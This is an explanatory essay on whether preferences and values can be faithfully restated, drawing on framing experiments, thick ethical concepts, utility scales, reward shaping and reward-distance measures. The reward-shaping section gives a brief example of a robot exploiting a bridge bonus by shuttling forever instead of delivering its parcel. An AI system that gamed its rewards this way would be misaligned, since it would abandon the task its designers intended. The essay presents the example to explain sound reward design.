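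- **More deliberation.** Reading a foreign language takes effort, which may lead people to think more carefully about the numbers of lives.
- **Different norms.** People learn most moral rules in their native language, so a foreign one may bring fewer of them to mind.

The result for the milder dilemma fits the weaker-emotion explanation well, because switching a trolley to another track is less horrifying than pushing someone. In *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) tried to separate weaker emotion from more deliberation by comparing dilemmas in which causing harm would save more lives with dilemmas in which it wouldn't. Their results supported weaker emotion over more deliberation. Emotion is harder to separate from norms, because breaking a rule is part of what makes the push upsetting.

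If weaker emotion is the cause, it isn't clear which language gives a person's real preference. Someone might say that the foreign language let him see that five deaths are worse than one. He might equally say that his horror at pushing the man was part of what he cared about, and that the translation kept the facts but removed some of his reason to object. The experiments don't settle which view is right. They show only that he would probably have answered differently in the other language.

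### Language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put similar questions to language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and then looked for a utility function that fitted the choices. They found that one usually fitted the larger models' choices well, and that it changed little when they reworded the questions or translated them into other languages.

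In other studies, stated preferences look much less stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave models survey questions about cultural values and found that the answers varied with changes in format that should have made no difference. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on moral dilemmas. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to take it. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

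These findings are compatible, because a utility function can stay nearly the same overall while particular choices flip. Suppose a model's choices give five outcomes utilities of 0, 25, 50, 51 and 100, and rewording the questions swaps the utilities of the third and fourth outcomes. The two sets of utilities have a correlation above 0.999, even though the model has reversed its choice between those two outcomes. Fitted utilities are therefore reliable for checking whether a model ranks curing a disease above finding a lost umbrella, but much less useful for a dilemma where the options have nearly equal utilities.

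Averaging can also hide the effect of order. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose whichever outcome came first would look indifferent between the two. That is a fair summary of its choices, but a user who asks the question once would get a definite answer that depends on the order.

### Three explanations of a flip

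When someone answers differently after a change of wording, there are at least three possible explanations. She may have had a definite but different preference each time. She may have read the two versions as different questions. Or she may have had no preference until someone asked, in which case the wording swayed her answer.

The last possibility, that someone prefers neither option, is easy to overlook because most experiments require an answer. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, notes that Tversky and Kahneman didn't let people say they were indifferent, although both programmes save 200 people on average. Having no preference differs from being exactly indifferent. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 and can't be more precise. She may have no preference between the hat and $14,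 and still have none between the hat and $15. If she were exactly indifferent between the hat and $14, she would prefer $15 to the hat.

Asking people about their conflicting answers doesn't settle which explanation is right. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that such people are typically puzzled and wish to be consistent but, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, reported no data on this. In two experiments that Deborah Frisch published in 1993, 69 and 47 per cent of those who had flipped on the disease problem said that the two versions should receive the same answer. When McKenzie and colleagues later showed people both versions, about 20 per cent flipped. Those who flipped rated answering differently as more reasonable than the others did (1.3 against 0.1, on a scale from −3 to 3), and arguments for and against consistency barely changed anyone's rating. But people could call a flip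 reasonable either because the questions seemed different to them or because neither programme seemed better.

A better design would first rule out different readings of the two wordings. The experimenter could state under both wordings that exactly 200 people will live and exactly 400 will die, explain that a coin toss decided whether to use the word "saved" or "dead", and ask each participant how many people would be alive at the end. If preferences then stop flipping between the wordings, people had probably been reading the questions differently or learning something from the choice of words.

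For people whose choice still changes with the wording, the experimenter could vary the number the certain programme saves, from 100 to 300 in steps of ten, to find where each person starts to prefer it to the gamble. Half the participants would start at 100 and half at 300, and everyone would repeat the task in both wordings on several days. Suppose one woman switches at 150 whenever the question is about people saved, and at 260 whenever it is about people dying. If those numbers hold from day to day and from either starting point, she has a definite preference in each wording. If she switches at 140 when she starts at 100 and at 270 when she starts at 300, she probably had no settled preference between 140 and 270.

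| Explanation | When both versions allow only one reading | On another day, with the same wording | When the numbers start from the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| She read the questions differently | The flip stops | She switches at about the same number | She switches at about the same number |
| Her preference changes with the wording | The flip continues | She switches at about the same number | She switches at about the same number |
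| She had no preference beforehand | The flip may continue | She may switch at a different number | She may switch at a different number |

The main weakness of this design is that people remember their answers. Someone with no preference may choose 180 on the first day because she has to stop somewhere, then repeat it to be consistent. Her later answers would make it look as though she had a firm preference from the start. The most useful comparison is therefore between the first answers of people who started from opposite ends, because people who make up their answers should differ according to where they started. This comparison can show that many people in a group had no preference, but it can't identify which people they were.

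With a language model, memory is much less of a problem, because the experimenter can ask each question in a new conversation and repeat it thousands of times. But it is harder to check how the model read the question, since its explanation is another piece of text that may vary with the wording. The experimenter would also need to ask every question both ways. If a model says "no" to "Should I push him?" and "no" to "Should I refrain from pushing him?", we can't tell from either answer what it prefers, or whether it prefers anything.

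## Can a value be restated without value words?

The framing experiments changed only a few words in a question. A more ambitious restatement would remove every value word. Suppose Ruth values kindness, and a sociologist wants to record this in terms that neither praise nor blame anyone. The sociologist lists the acts that Ruth counts as kind, writing down only who did what, in what circumstances, and what happened next.

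The list soon becomes very mixed. Ruth told one friend that his novel wasn't ready to send to publishers, but said nothing to another whose novel had the same faults and was already in the shops. She thinks both acts were kind. Tactful acts are just as varied. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, points out that someone can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, by staying and attracting attention, or even by rudely interrupting a speaker who is about to make a blunder. Ruth's brain may also realise her valuing of kindness in several ways, but the sociologist is troubled by the variety of the acts.

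### Hare's split

Philosophers call "kind" a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thick concepts, such as kind, courageous, selfish and cruel, with thin ones, such as right and bad. If we hear that Ruth did something kind, we know roughly what sort of act it was as well as that it was good, whereas "something good" could mean that she repaid a debt or voted.

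The philosopher R. M. Hare, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, thought that we could separate the description from the evaluation. For "kind", his analysis would run:

An act is kind if and only if it is K, and it is good because it is K.

Here K is a description with no value words. The "because" connects the two parts. Without it, giving a stranger directions might count as kind even if the only good thing about it was that it made him leave the doorstep. Hare added that anyone who judges an act good because it is K is logically committed to judging every other K act good. So the K acts and the kind acts are the same acts. If Hare was right, the sociologist only has to find K to have a complete record of which acts Ruth values, even if she leaves out the praise.

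### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that a value word such as "kind" may have no matching description free of value words. If it had one, an outsider who didn't share the concern that gives the word its point could learn to notice which acts fitted the description, and so apply the word to new acts as well as anyone. McDowell thought it implausible that an outsider could do this. As Roberts reconstructs the argument, a ready explanation is that kind acts share no descriptive feature for the outsider to notice.

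If kindness supervenes on descriptive features, two acts can't differ in kindness without also differing descriptively. McDowell argued that this doesn't guarantee a descriptive feature common to all kind acts, because it requires only that each of them differ descriptively from every act that isn't kind. Philosophers now call a value concept "shapeless" if no descriptive similarity unites the things it applies to.

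The best support for shapelessness comes from examples, and Väyrynen quotes two good ones in *Shapelessness in Context*. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't cruel. Simon Kirchin imagines a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it can be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to give her the chocolate. Further facts could keep reversing the verdict, and it is hard to see which would be the last.

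An obvious suggestion for K is "done out of concern for how someone else feels". This covers most of the examples, but it also covers a man who buys his alcoholic brother a drink because he can't bear to see him miserable. We could exclude that case by changing K to "done out of concern for what is good for someone else", but "good" is a value word.

Some defenders of the split accept all this and change the analysis. Roberts finds one option in Simon Blackburn's work, which is to drop Hare's claim about logical commitment. Blackburn's example is people who say "fat" with a sneer. They might not say it of the opera singer Pavarotti, who was fat, because they admired him so much in other ways. The description stays the same, and the speaker's attitude helps decide which fat people the sneer applies to. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka instead propose that the meaning of "kind" specifies only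 the general type of feature that makes an act kind, such as having something to do with other people's feelings. We must then use our own values to work out which features of that type count.

Roberts concludes that the outsider refutes only the version on which K picks out exactly the kind acts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, similarly objects that the argument assumes too much about what McDowell's opponents must believe. Both are right about the analysis of the word "kind". But only Hare's version would have given the sociologist a restatement without value words, because each version that survives relies on someone's evaluation to determine which acts are kind.

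### The twenty-first case

Suppose Nadia and Owen volunteer at a day centre. Nadia values kindness. Owen wants to follow the manager's list, which describes twenty occasions when a volunteer knew something unwelcome about a visitor. Every description answers the same five questions and uses no value words:

- Could the visitor still do anything about it?
- Had the visitor asked?
- Was anyone else present?
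- Did the volunteer know the visitor well?
- Was the visitor already upset?

No two of the twenty occasions have the same five answers. On the list, the volunteer speaks up on the twelve occasions when the visitor could still do something, such as when a man had filled in a benefits form wrongly but hadn't posted it. The volunteer keeps quiet on the other eight, when the visitor could do nothing and hadn't asked. Nadia agrees with all twenty entries, so for months she and Owen behave alike.

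Then a man asks Nadia and Owen how his daughter died in a climbing accident. They both know, and the truth is painful. He can do nothing about it now, but he has asked three times and lies awake imagining worse. Nadia tells him. Owen's list doesn't include this case, so he looks for a rule behind the entries and settles on "speak up only if the person can still do something about it". The rule fits all twenty entries, so Owen says nothing.

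Owen could revise his rule to "speak up if the person can still do something about it or has asked", which fits all twenty-one cases. The next week, a woman about to give a speech asks whether people laughed at her last one. They did. Nadia says they can talk about it afterwards, but Owen follows his new rule and tells her.

Five yes-or-no questions allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of answers, and the list covers twenty of them. Each of the remaining twelve could favour speaking or silence, so 2¹² = 4,096 ways of completing the list agree with every entry. Half of these favour speaking on the question about the daughter and half favour silence, so Owen's mistake wasn't carelessness. Simpler rules may be more likely to be right, but Owen had already chosen the simplest one. The two new cases may also differ in ways that none of the five questions covers, such as how soon the woman has to speak.

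### Jackson, Pettit and Smith's reply

However, Nadia was once in much the same position as Owen. As a child, she heard people apply the word "kind" to a limited number of acts, and she learned to apply it to new ones. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith base their reply to McDowell on this kind of learning in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They argue that human beings are finite and can't learn a word by meeting every case it applies to. If they can still apply it correctly to new cases, the best explanation is that the cases follow a pattern and that learners have picked it up. Tsu (2012) sets out and criticises this argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

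The pattern can be a list of alternative features. Wittgenstein denied that all games have anything in common, and said that they are united only by overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that if some games share feature F₁, others F₂ and the rest F₃, then all of them have the feature "F₁ or F₂ or F₃". This differs from saying that any twenty acts share the feature of being one of those twenty, because a list of features would help Owen with a new case and a list of past acts wouldn't.

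Their second argument starts from the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. In their example, we learn that someone broke a promise and judge that it was wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life, and judge that it was right. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and go back to our first judgement. Each change of verdict follows a change in the descriptive information. They argue that if right acts shared no descriptive pattern, it would be incredible that we apply the word "right" to them so consistently.

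Tsu objects that nobody has stated the pattern. If it is simple enough for a child to learn, it is odd that no adult can state it, and if it is too complex to state, Jackson, Pettit and Smith should explain how a child learns it. The challenge is reasonable, but it doesn't show that there is no pattern. Children learn to speak grammatically long before they can state a rule of grammar, and linguists are still working out some of the rules.

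Tsu also argues that we may learn words in other ways. According to Eleanor Rosch's work on concepts, people learn the features of typical examples, which is why they recognise robins as birds faster than they do penguins. Other researchers think we learn rules of thumb with exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins". These theories count against the idea that learning the word "bird" requires a feature that all birds share. But "close enough to a robin" is still a descriptive pattern if we can measure closeness without value words, and so is a rule of thumb if we can describe its exceptions that way. Defenders of shapelessness would have to show that we can't do this for kindness, and the evidence about birds doesn't bear on that.

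### Seeing the pattern from inside

McDowell says people can apply a value word to new cases because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes similar interests, feelings and senses of humour. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner may watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still have no idea why they count as pious. On this view, the acts belong together because of how people with a certain concern respond to them.

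This explains Owen's failures well, but it leaves open whether a person must have the concern or only understand it. A con artist may know what a lonely widow would find kind, and may judge new cases as reliably as Nadia does, without caring about the widow. So Owen could probably match Nadia's judgments if he learned to imagine what she would care about in each new case. But he would then be relying on her concern rather than on a description of the acts.

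The sociologist could try restating "kind" as "an act that Nadia would call kind". The only value word here is the one attributed to Nadia, and an outsider could sort new acts by asking her. But Nadia can be wrong, for instance when she is tired or when someone has charmed her. We could add "when she is judging well", but "well" is another value word. Also, when Nadia told the father how his daughter died, she did it for his sake, not out of concern for her own opinion of the act.

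None of this shows that kind acts lack a descriptive pattern. Perhaps only people with the concern can easily pick out such a pattern, much as a sommelier notices differences between wines that a chemist could also measure. Tsu's criticisms damage Jackson, Pettit and Smith's claim that there must be a pattern, but Tsu notes that McDowell claimed only that there need not be one.

### No finite list, or no description at all

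The sociologist's failure to find a finite list is weaker evidence than it looks. We can distinguish three claims:

1. Nobody has found a finite description, free of value words, that fits all and only the kind acts.
2. No such finite description exists.
3. No descriptive equivalent of any kind exists, finite or infinite.

The examples of chocolate and spinal taps strongly support the first claim. They give some support to the second, because there seems to be no end to the exceptions. They don't support the third, which is false if kindness supervenes on the descriptive facts.

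Suppose we describe every possible kind act completely, including its circumstances and history, without using value words. Joining these descriptions with "or" gives one long description, D. Every kind act fits D because D includes that act's description. Any act that fits D matches some kind act in every descriptive respect, so it must also be kind, since two acts can't differ in kindness without differing descriptively. D therefore applies to all kind acts and no others.

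Supervenience is itself open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* notes that if thick concepts pick out properties with inseparable evaluative and descriptive sides, a difference in those properties might not be traceable to any descriptive difference. Someone who accepts this can reject D. But most people who are drawn to McDowell's argument also want to keep supervenience, and he presented shapelessness as compatible with it.

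D would be useless to the sociologist because it is infinitely long and she would have to know which acts are kind before she could write it. It also doesn't refute McDowell, because its entries may be as unlike one another as the kinds of money on Fodor's list. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need a descriptive pattern between D and the manager's twenty cases, one that is finite and that learners can pick up. Their argument from learning makes it plausible that such a pattern exists but doesn't prove it. Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that the pattern doesn't exist. He adds that even if it were shown to be too complex for us to think or put into words, that wouldn't be enough to show that it doesn't exist.

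He also separates what a word means from what it applies to. Even if no description is part of the meaning of "kind", one might still fit all and only the kind acts, and we might discover it by investigation. People used table salt for thousands of years before learning that it was sodium chloride.

Väyrynen also argues that the difficulty may have little to do with values. It is also hard to say what all painful experiences have in common without using "painful" or a similar word, and philosophers have had trouble defining even "horse" and "red". So if the sociologist can't restate "kind", the reason may only be that most words are hard to restate exactly.

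Even a perfect description might not restate what Nadia values. Suppose Owen followed D. He and Nadia would then agree and act alike in every possible case. But if a misprint had reversed the entry about the father and his daughter, Owen would have kept silent, while Nadia would have told the father and reported the error.

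## When do two utility functions express the same values?

Decision theorists restate preferences without value words whenever they assign numbers to outcomes. They have an exact rule for when two sets of numbers represent the same preferences, though no one has such a rule for descriptions of kindness. The rule works well for a single choice between gambles but needs changing for agents that make a series of decisions. Sometimes we can't determine which of two utility functions an agent has from any choice she could make.

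### Joan's happiness on another scale

We supposed that Ruth is indifferent between Joan being content and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of making Joan happy and a 30 per cent chance of making her miserable. Here are Ruth's utilities and two other sets of numbers that put the outcomes in the same order.

| | Happy | Content | Miserable | The gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's utilities | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
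| Scale A | 15 | 12 | 5 | 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12 |
| Scale B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 |

Scale A multiplies Ruth's utilities by 10 and adds 5. On this scale, the gamble is still worth exactly as much as Joan's being content, so scale A represents the same preferences. Scale B doesn't, because someone with scale B's utilities would prefer the gamble.

If u represents a person's preferences between gambles, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. A gamble's expected utility changes in the same way as the utilities of its outcomes, so the order of the gambles stays the same. The gambles determine how far "content" lies along the way from "miserable" to "happy". On scale A this is (12 − 5)/(15 − 5) = 0.7, as it was for Ruth, but on scale B it is 0.5. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so if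 Ruth uses scale A and Joan's brother uses numbers between 0 and 1, her larger numbers are no evidence that she cares more.

### Paying a robot for progress

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from numerical rewards, face the same question about series of decisions. A reward function assigns a number to each move from one state to another. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor is 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 on the second move counts as 9.

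When the main reward is far away, a program may take a long time to find it, so programmers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing the best policies. The programmer gives each state s a number, its potential Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor.

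Suppose a delivery robot can be at the depot, at a bridge or at the house, where its journey ends. It gets a reward of 10 for arriving via the bridge and 6 for arriving across a muddy field. The programmer gives the depot a potential of 2, the bridge 5 and the house 0.

| Move | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bridge to house | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
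| Bridge back to depot | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Depot to house, across the field | 6 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 |

Going by the bridge was originally worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going by the field was worth 6. With the new rewards, the bridge is worth 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 and the field 4. Both totals fall by 2, the potential of the depot, so the bridge is still better by 3. The total for any other route also falls by 2, because the robot loses on leaving a state whatever it gained for reaching it.

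A careless bonus is not taken back later. If the programmer gave the robot 3 points every time it reached the bridge, shuttling between the depot and the bridge forever would be worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8. Delivering the parcel would be worth only 3 + 9 = 12, so the robot would never deliver it. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs to rewards of this kind. They also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, only their own kind of change and positive rescaling are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

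The robot's behavior gives no reason to think it has come to value bridges, though someone reading the new rewards one at a time might conclude that it has. With people, it is less clear that only behavior matters. A hiker who is thrilled at each milestone and feels flat at the summit might choose the same routes as one who is thrilled only at the summit. On the theory that desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, the two hikers have different desires.

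### A bridge that holds half the time

Shaping is one of several changes that can leave conduct the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes of reward preserve which kinds of behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use a later result about the ranking of all policies. The main results for a fixed environment are these:

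| What stays the same | Changes of reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The best policies | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state |
| The ranking of all policies | Shaping, positive rescaling, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| The policy of an agent that makes random errors of a known kind | Shaping, and moving reward between results in the same way |
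| Preferences between gambles over whole journeys | Shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, positive rescaling, and changes to moves the agent can never reach |

Two utility functions can agree on the best policy but rank other policies differently. Suppose a robot can go by the bridge, which is worth 9, or cross the field, which is worth 6. If we raise the reward for crossing the field to 8, the robot should still go by the bridge. But if a faulty robot turns back at the bridge half the time, its policy is worth about 7.6, which was better than crossing the field before the change and is worse after it. The change therefore matters to someone deciding which way to send the faulty robot.

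An agent's errors can reveal how strongly it prefers one option to another. In the standard model of errors, an agent choosing between two journeys picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if it is better by 3. An observer can therefore work out the size of the difference by counting errors, whereas an agent that never erred would reveal only which journey it preferred. Doubling every reward raises the 73 per cent to 88, so the rescaling that was harmless for Ruth changes this agent's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferences from errors depend heavily on the exact form the errors take.

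Moving reward from one outcome to another can leave two agents with opposite aims but the same ranking of policies. Suppose the bridge is now rotten and leads straight from the depot to the house. Half the time it holds and the robot reaches the house. Otherwise the robot falls into the river, and its journey ends either way. One robot gets 10 for reaching the house and nothing for falling into the river, while another gets the reverse. Crossing has an expected reward of 5 for both, so if each can get 4 by staying at the depot, both will cross.

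Then someone repairs the bridge, so that it holds nine times out of ten. Crossing is now worth 9 to the first robot and 1 to the second, so the second stays at the depot. Before the repair, they agreed about every policy available to them, although one was rewarded for making the delivery and the other for falling in the water. We could have discovered this difference earlier if we had been able to offer them a choice between a certain delivery and a certain fall, because preferences between gambles over whole journeys do distinguish their rewards.

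Skalse and colleagues prove that this can be a general problem for programs that learn a reward function from behaviour. If the data can't distinguish rewards that differ in this way, and enough of the odds change, the learned function may be almost unconstrained in the new environment.

### Measuring the difference

Researchers also want to know how far apart two reward functions are when they aren't equivalent. Subtracting one from the other is a poor method. Multiplying a reward function by a million greatly changes its numbers but not the policies it leads to. If the rewards are tiny, negating them barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking of policies.

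*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which removes harmless differences before comparing. It first replaces the reward for each move by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where a is the action taken, E stands for an average, and A, S and S′ are a random action and two random states. If someone has shaped R, the first term contains an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the terms in brackets contain the same quantity with the opposite sign, so the shaping cancels out. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions and calculates √((1 − ρ)/2). Because correlation ignores scale and shift, the result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. We can apply this second step to Ruth's utilities, giving the three outcomes equal weight. The distance from her utilities to scale A is 0, to scale B about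 0.11, and to their own negative 1.

In experiments, EPIC gave a distance of zero between equivalent rewards that two other methods treated as different. The EPIC distance between a learned reward function and the true one also predicted how well agents trained on the learned function would do, even in new environments.

However, some of EPIC's random moves could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned function is often inaccurate about moves unlike those in its training data, and proposes averaging over moves that the environment allows. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) considers the case where the data contain only a few of the possible moves. It still requires that functions differing only by shaping, scale or shift be at distance zero.

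The STARC distances remove shaping and any movement of reward between the possible results of an action, then divide out the scale. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, which is roughly the most an agent could lose under one reward function while doing better under the other. They argue that EPIC lacks these guarantees.

But STARC distances depend on the environment, and EPIC distances don't. As long as the bridge is rotten, the robot that aims to make a delivery and the one that aims to get dunked have a STARC distance of zero but a positive EPIC distance. Zero is the right answer for an engineer whose robots will never leave that bridge, but not for anyone who wants to know what the robots are trying to achieve.

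### Pleasure, numbness and pain

These distances all compare rewards for the same states, so they assume we know which state is which. Suppose Vera ranks pleasure above numbness and numbness above pain, while Ivo ranks them in reverse. Each gives their top-ranked state a utility of 1, the middle one 0.5 and the bottom one 0.

If we match Vera's pleasure with Ivo's pain, her numbness with his, and her pain with his pleasure, their preferences correspond perfectly, including their preferences over gambles. Mathematicians call such a match an isomorphism. If the states were labelled in two unknown languages, a translator with both sets of numbers couldn't tell whether Vera and Ivo agreed about everything or almost nothing. Any two rankings of three things without ties have the same order structure, so Vera's ranking would also match a ranking of three pizzas.

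More detail helps only a little. If Vera gave numbness 0.7 and Ivo gave it 0.3, their utility functions would no longer match, because the gaps would differ. But they would also fail to match if Ivo gave numbness 0.3 and ranked pleasure first, as Vera does. We can infer from the mismatch that they disagree about something, but not whether either of them likes pain.

The translator could also look at what leads to each state. Perhaps Vera's top state usually follows honey and Ivo's a burn. The translator could learn a lot from this, but only by already knowing which events are burns. Without some prior link between the labels and the world, "honey" and "burn" are two more labels to match. An agent that replaced its whole model of the world, like de Blanc's, would need a similar link between its old states and its new ones.

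The link can't come from the preferences alone, either. If we define "pain" as whatever someone ranks lowest, Ivo's top state isn't pain, and his disagreement with Vera disappears by definition. Putnam comes close to this definition when he suggests that a creature in pain must rank signals of damage very low. Lewis thought a madman could be in pain without any inclination to stop it. He could say that Ivo's top state is pain because that state plays the role of pain in people generally. On that view, Ivo and Vera do want opposite things.

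### A growing love of music

Even when we know exactly what someone chooses, there may be more than one way to explain why. Suppose Joan listens to string quartets for one hour a week at age 20 and four hours a week at age 40. Most people would say she has acquired a taste for them. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as constant over time and the same for everyone, and explain changes like Joan's by changes in prices and incomes.

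On their account, Joan wants music appreciation, which she produces from her time and her skill as a listener. Her skill grows as she listens, so each unit of appreciation takes less time. Its "shadow price", meaning what it costs her to produce, therefore falls even though quartets haven't become cheaper, and she consumes more of it.

Suppose a listener's appreciation M is her hours of listening h times her skill. She gets utility 6√M from it, and each hour of listening means giving up 3 units of utility from other activities. At 20 her skill is 1, and 6√h − 3h is highest when h = 1. By 40 her skill is 4, and 6√(4h) − 3h is highest when h = 4. Suppose instead that skill has no effect and her taste for listening has doubled, from 6√h to 12√h. This account predicts the same hours, because 6√(4h) equals 12√h.

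To decide between the two explanations, we need evidence about Joan's skill that doesn't come from how much she listens. We could test whether she can follow the viola part or notice when a theme returns. If she is no better at this than she was at 20, a change of taste looks more likely. We could also train her ear on exercises she finds dull and see whether she then listens to more quartets.

Ordinary evidence about musical education doesn't show whether lessons improve people's skill or change what they like. CultureCase (2025) summarises research by Loretta Ho, Blair Wheaton and Shyon Baumann at the University of Toronto, who found that music lessons at any time of life make a taste for classical music and opera more likely, and that longer exposure makes it more likely still. Either effect could explain this finding, and some people take lessons because they already like the music.

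Stigler and Becker wrote that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and asked economists to judge it by its results. They objected that appeals to changing tastes can explain anything. This is a fair objection, but it applies equally to appeals to a skill that nobody has measured, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the functions describing how households turn goods and time into what they want are very difficult to determine. An economist can reconcile any pattern of listening with constant tastes by assuming an unmeasured skill, much as relabelling Herb's shares made his choices consistent.

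Which account is true matters more for heroin. Stigler and Becker suggest that addicts have a constant taste for euphoria, and that each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. On their account, someone who foresaw this and took heroin anyway is better off than if the authorities had stopped him. If heroin changes what he wants, this no longer follows, because we would first have to decide whether to judge his life by what he wanted before taking it or by what he wanted afterward.

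### Getting the lowest score on the opposite test

Joan's case is open because we haven't measured something. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a tie that no amount of watching can break. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into conduct and includes all her biases and mistakes. Here are three accounts of why Ruth phones Joan:

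| Account of Ruth | Phoning | Ignoring | Insulting | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values Joan's happiness | 1 | 0 | −1 | Picks the highest number |
| She values Joan's misery | −1 | 0 | 1 | Picks the lowest number |
| She values nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does what Ruth does, whatever the numbers |

All three accounts predict that Ruth will phone. Repairing the bridge let us tell the robots apart, but no change of circumstances will let us tell these accounts apart, since reversing both the reward and the planner always gives the same action. An assistant that had to choose for Ruth would still need to know which account was true, because if it maximised the second reward function on her behalf, it would insult Joan.

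Preferring the simplest account may not lead us to the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any account of Ruth must contain enough information to generate all her behaviour. The third account contains that and almost nothing else, so it is about as simple as an account can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account would be longer, because it would have to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They prove that reversing both the planner and the reward changes the length only slightly in a reasonable programming language.

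A slight difference in length could matter, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an account's probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits would make the account on which Ruth values misery about a thousand times less likely. But that account isn't guaranteed to be the longer one. A program for Joan's misery needn't be longer than one for her happiness, and in some languages the code for picking the lowest number may be shorter than the code for picking the highest.

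A better reason to reject the second account is that minimising a cost and maximising its negative are the same procedure under two descriptions. Engineers often write programs that minimise a cost, and nobody thinks these programs value the cost and fail to achieve it. Similarly, if Ruth's brain contained a quantity that tracked Joan's misery, and she always acted to make it as low as possible, we would say she wanted Joan not to be miserable. On the functionalist view that a preference is whatever directs an agent's actions, the second account only relabels the first. The two accounts differ only if "what Ruth values" means something more than what guides her actions.

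Functionalism helps less with ordinary mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which people's willingness to pay for goods such as chocolate depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. Almost everyone would attribute this to a faulty planner, but a reward function on which chocolate really is worth more to people with high digits would fit the purchases equally well. It is harder still to tell whether a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to stop but is bad at it, or wants to smoke but has trouble admitting it.

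Asking him helps only if we assume that people usually say what they want, because his answer is more behaviour that the planner produces. His relief when the shops have run out of cigarettes helps only if we assume that people tend to be relieved when they get what they want. These assumptions are sensible, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative assumptions". They argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Examining the smoker's brain could show which processes made him light up, but we would still have to decide which of those processes express his values and which interfere with them.

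*Realism and representations in decision theory* makes a related point about beliefs. A person's preferences may fix her degrees of belief uniquely, but only given a rule for combining them with her utilities. If we multiply every degree of belief by ten and adjust the rule to compensate, we get the same preferences. This looks like another relabelling, but some other transformations are harder to see that way, and preferences alone don't determine which of the resulting descriptions is right either.

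### Four cakes

Stigler and Becker keep a person's tastes fixed and look for changes in other factors. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) let preferences change but keep fixed a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of properties. On their model, an agent ranks options by their "motivationally salient" properties, meaning the ones that move her when she forms the preference.

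Their example is a choice between four cakes. The agent ranks being both sweet and healthy first, then being healthy, then being sweet, then being neither. Her preferences depend on which properties are salient:

| Salient properties | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither |
| Sweetness | Both sweet cakes tie for first, and the others tie for last |
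| Health | Both healthy cakes tie for first, and the others tie for last |
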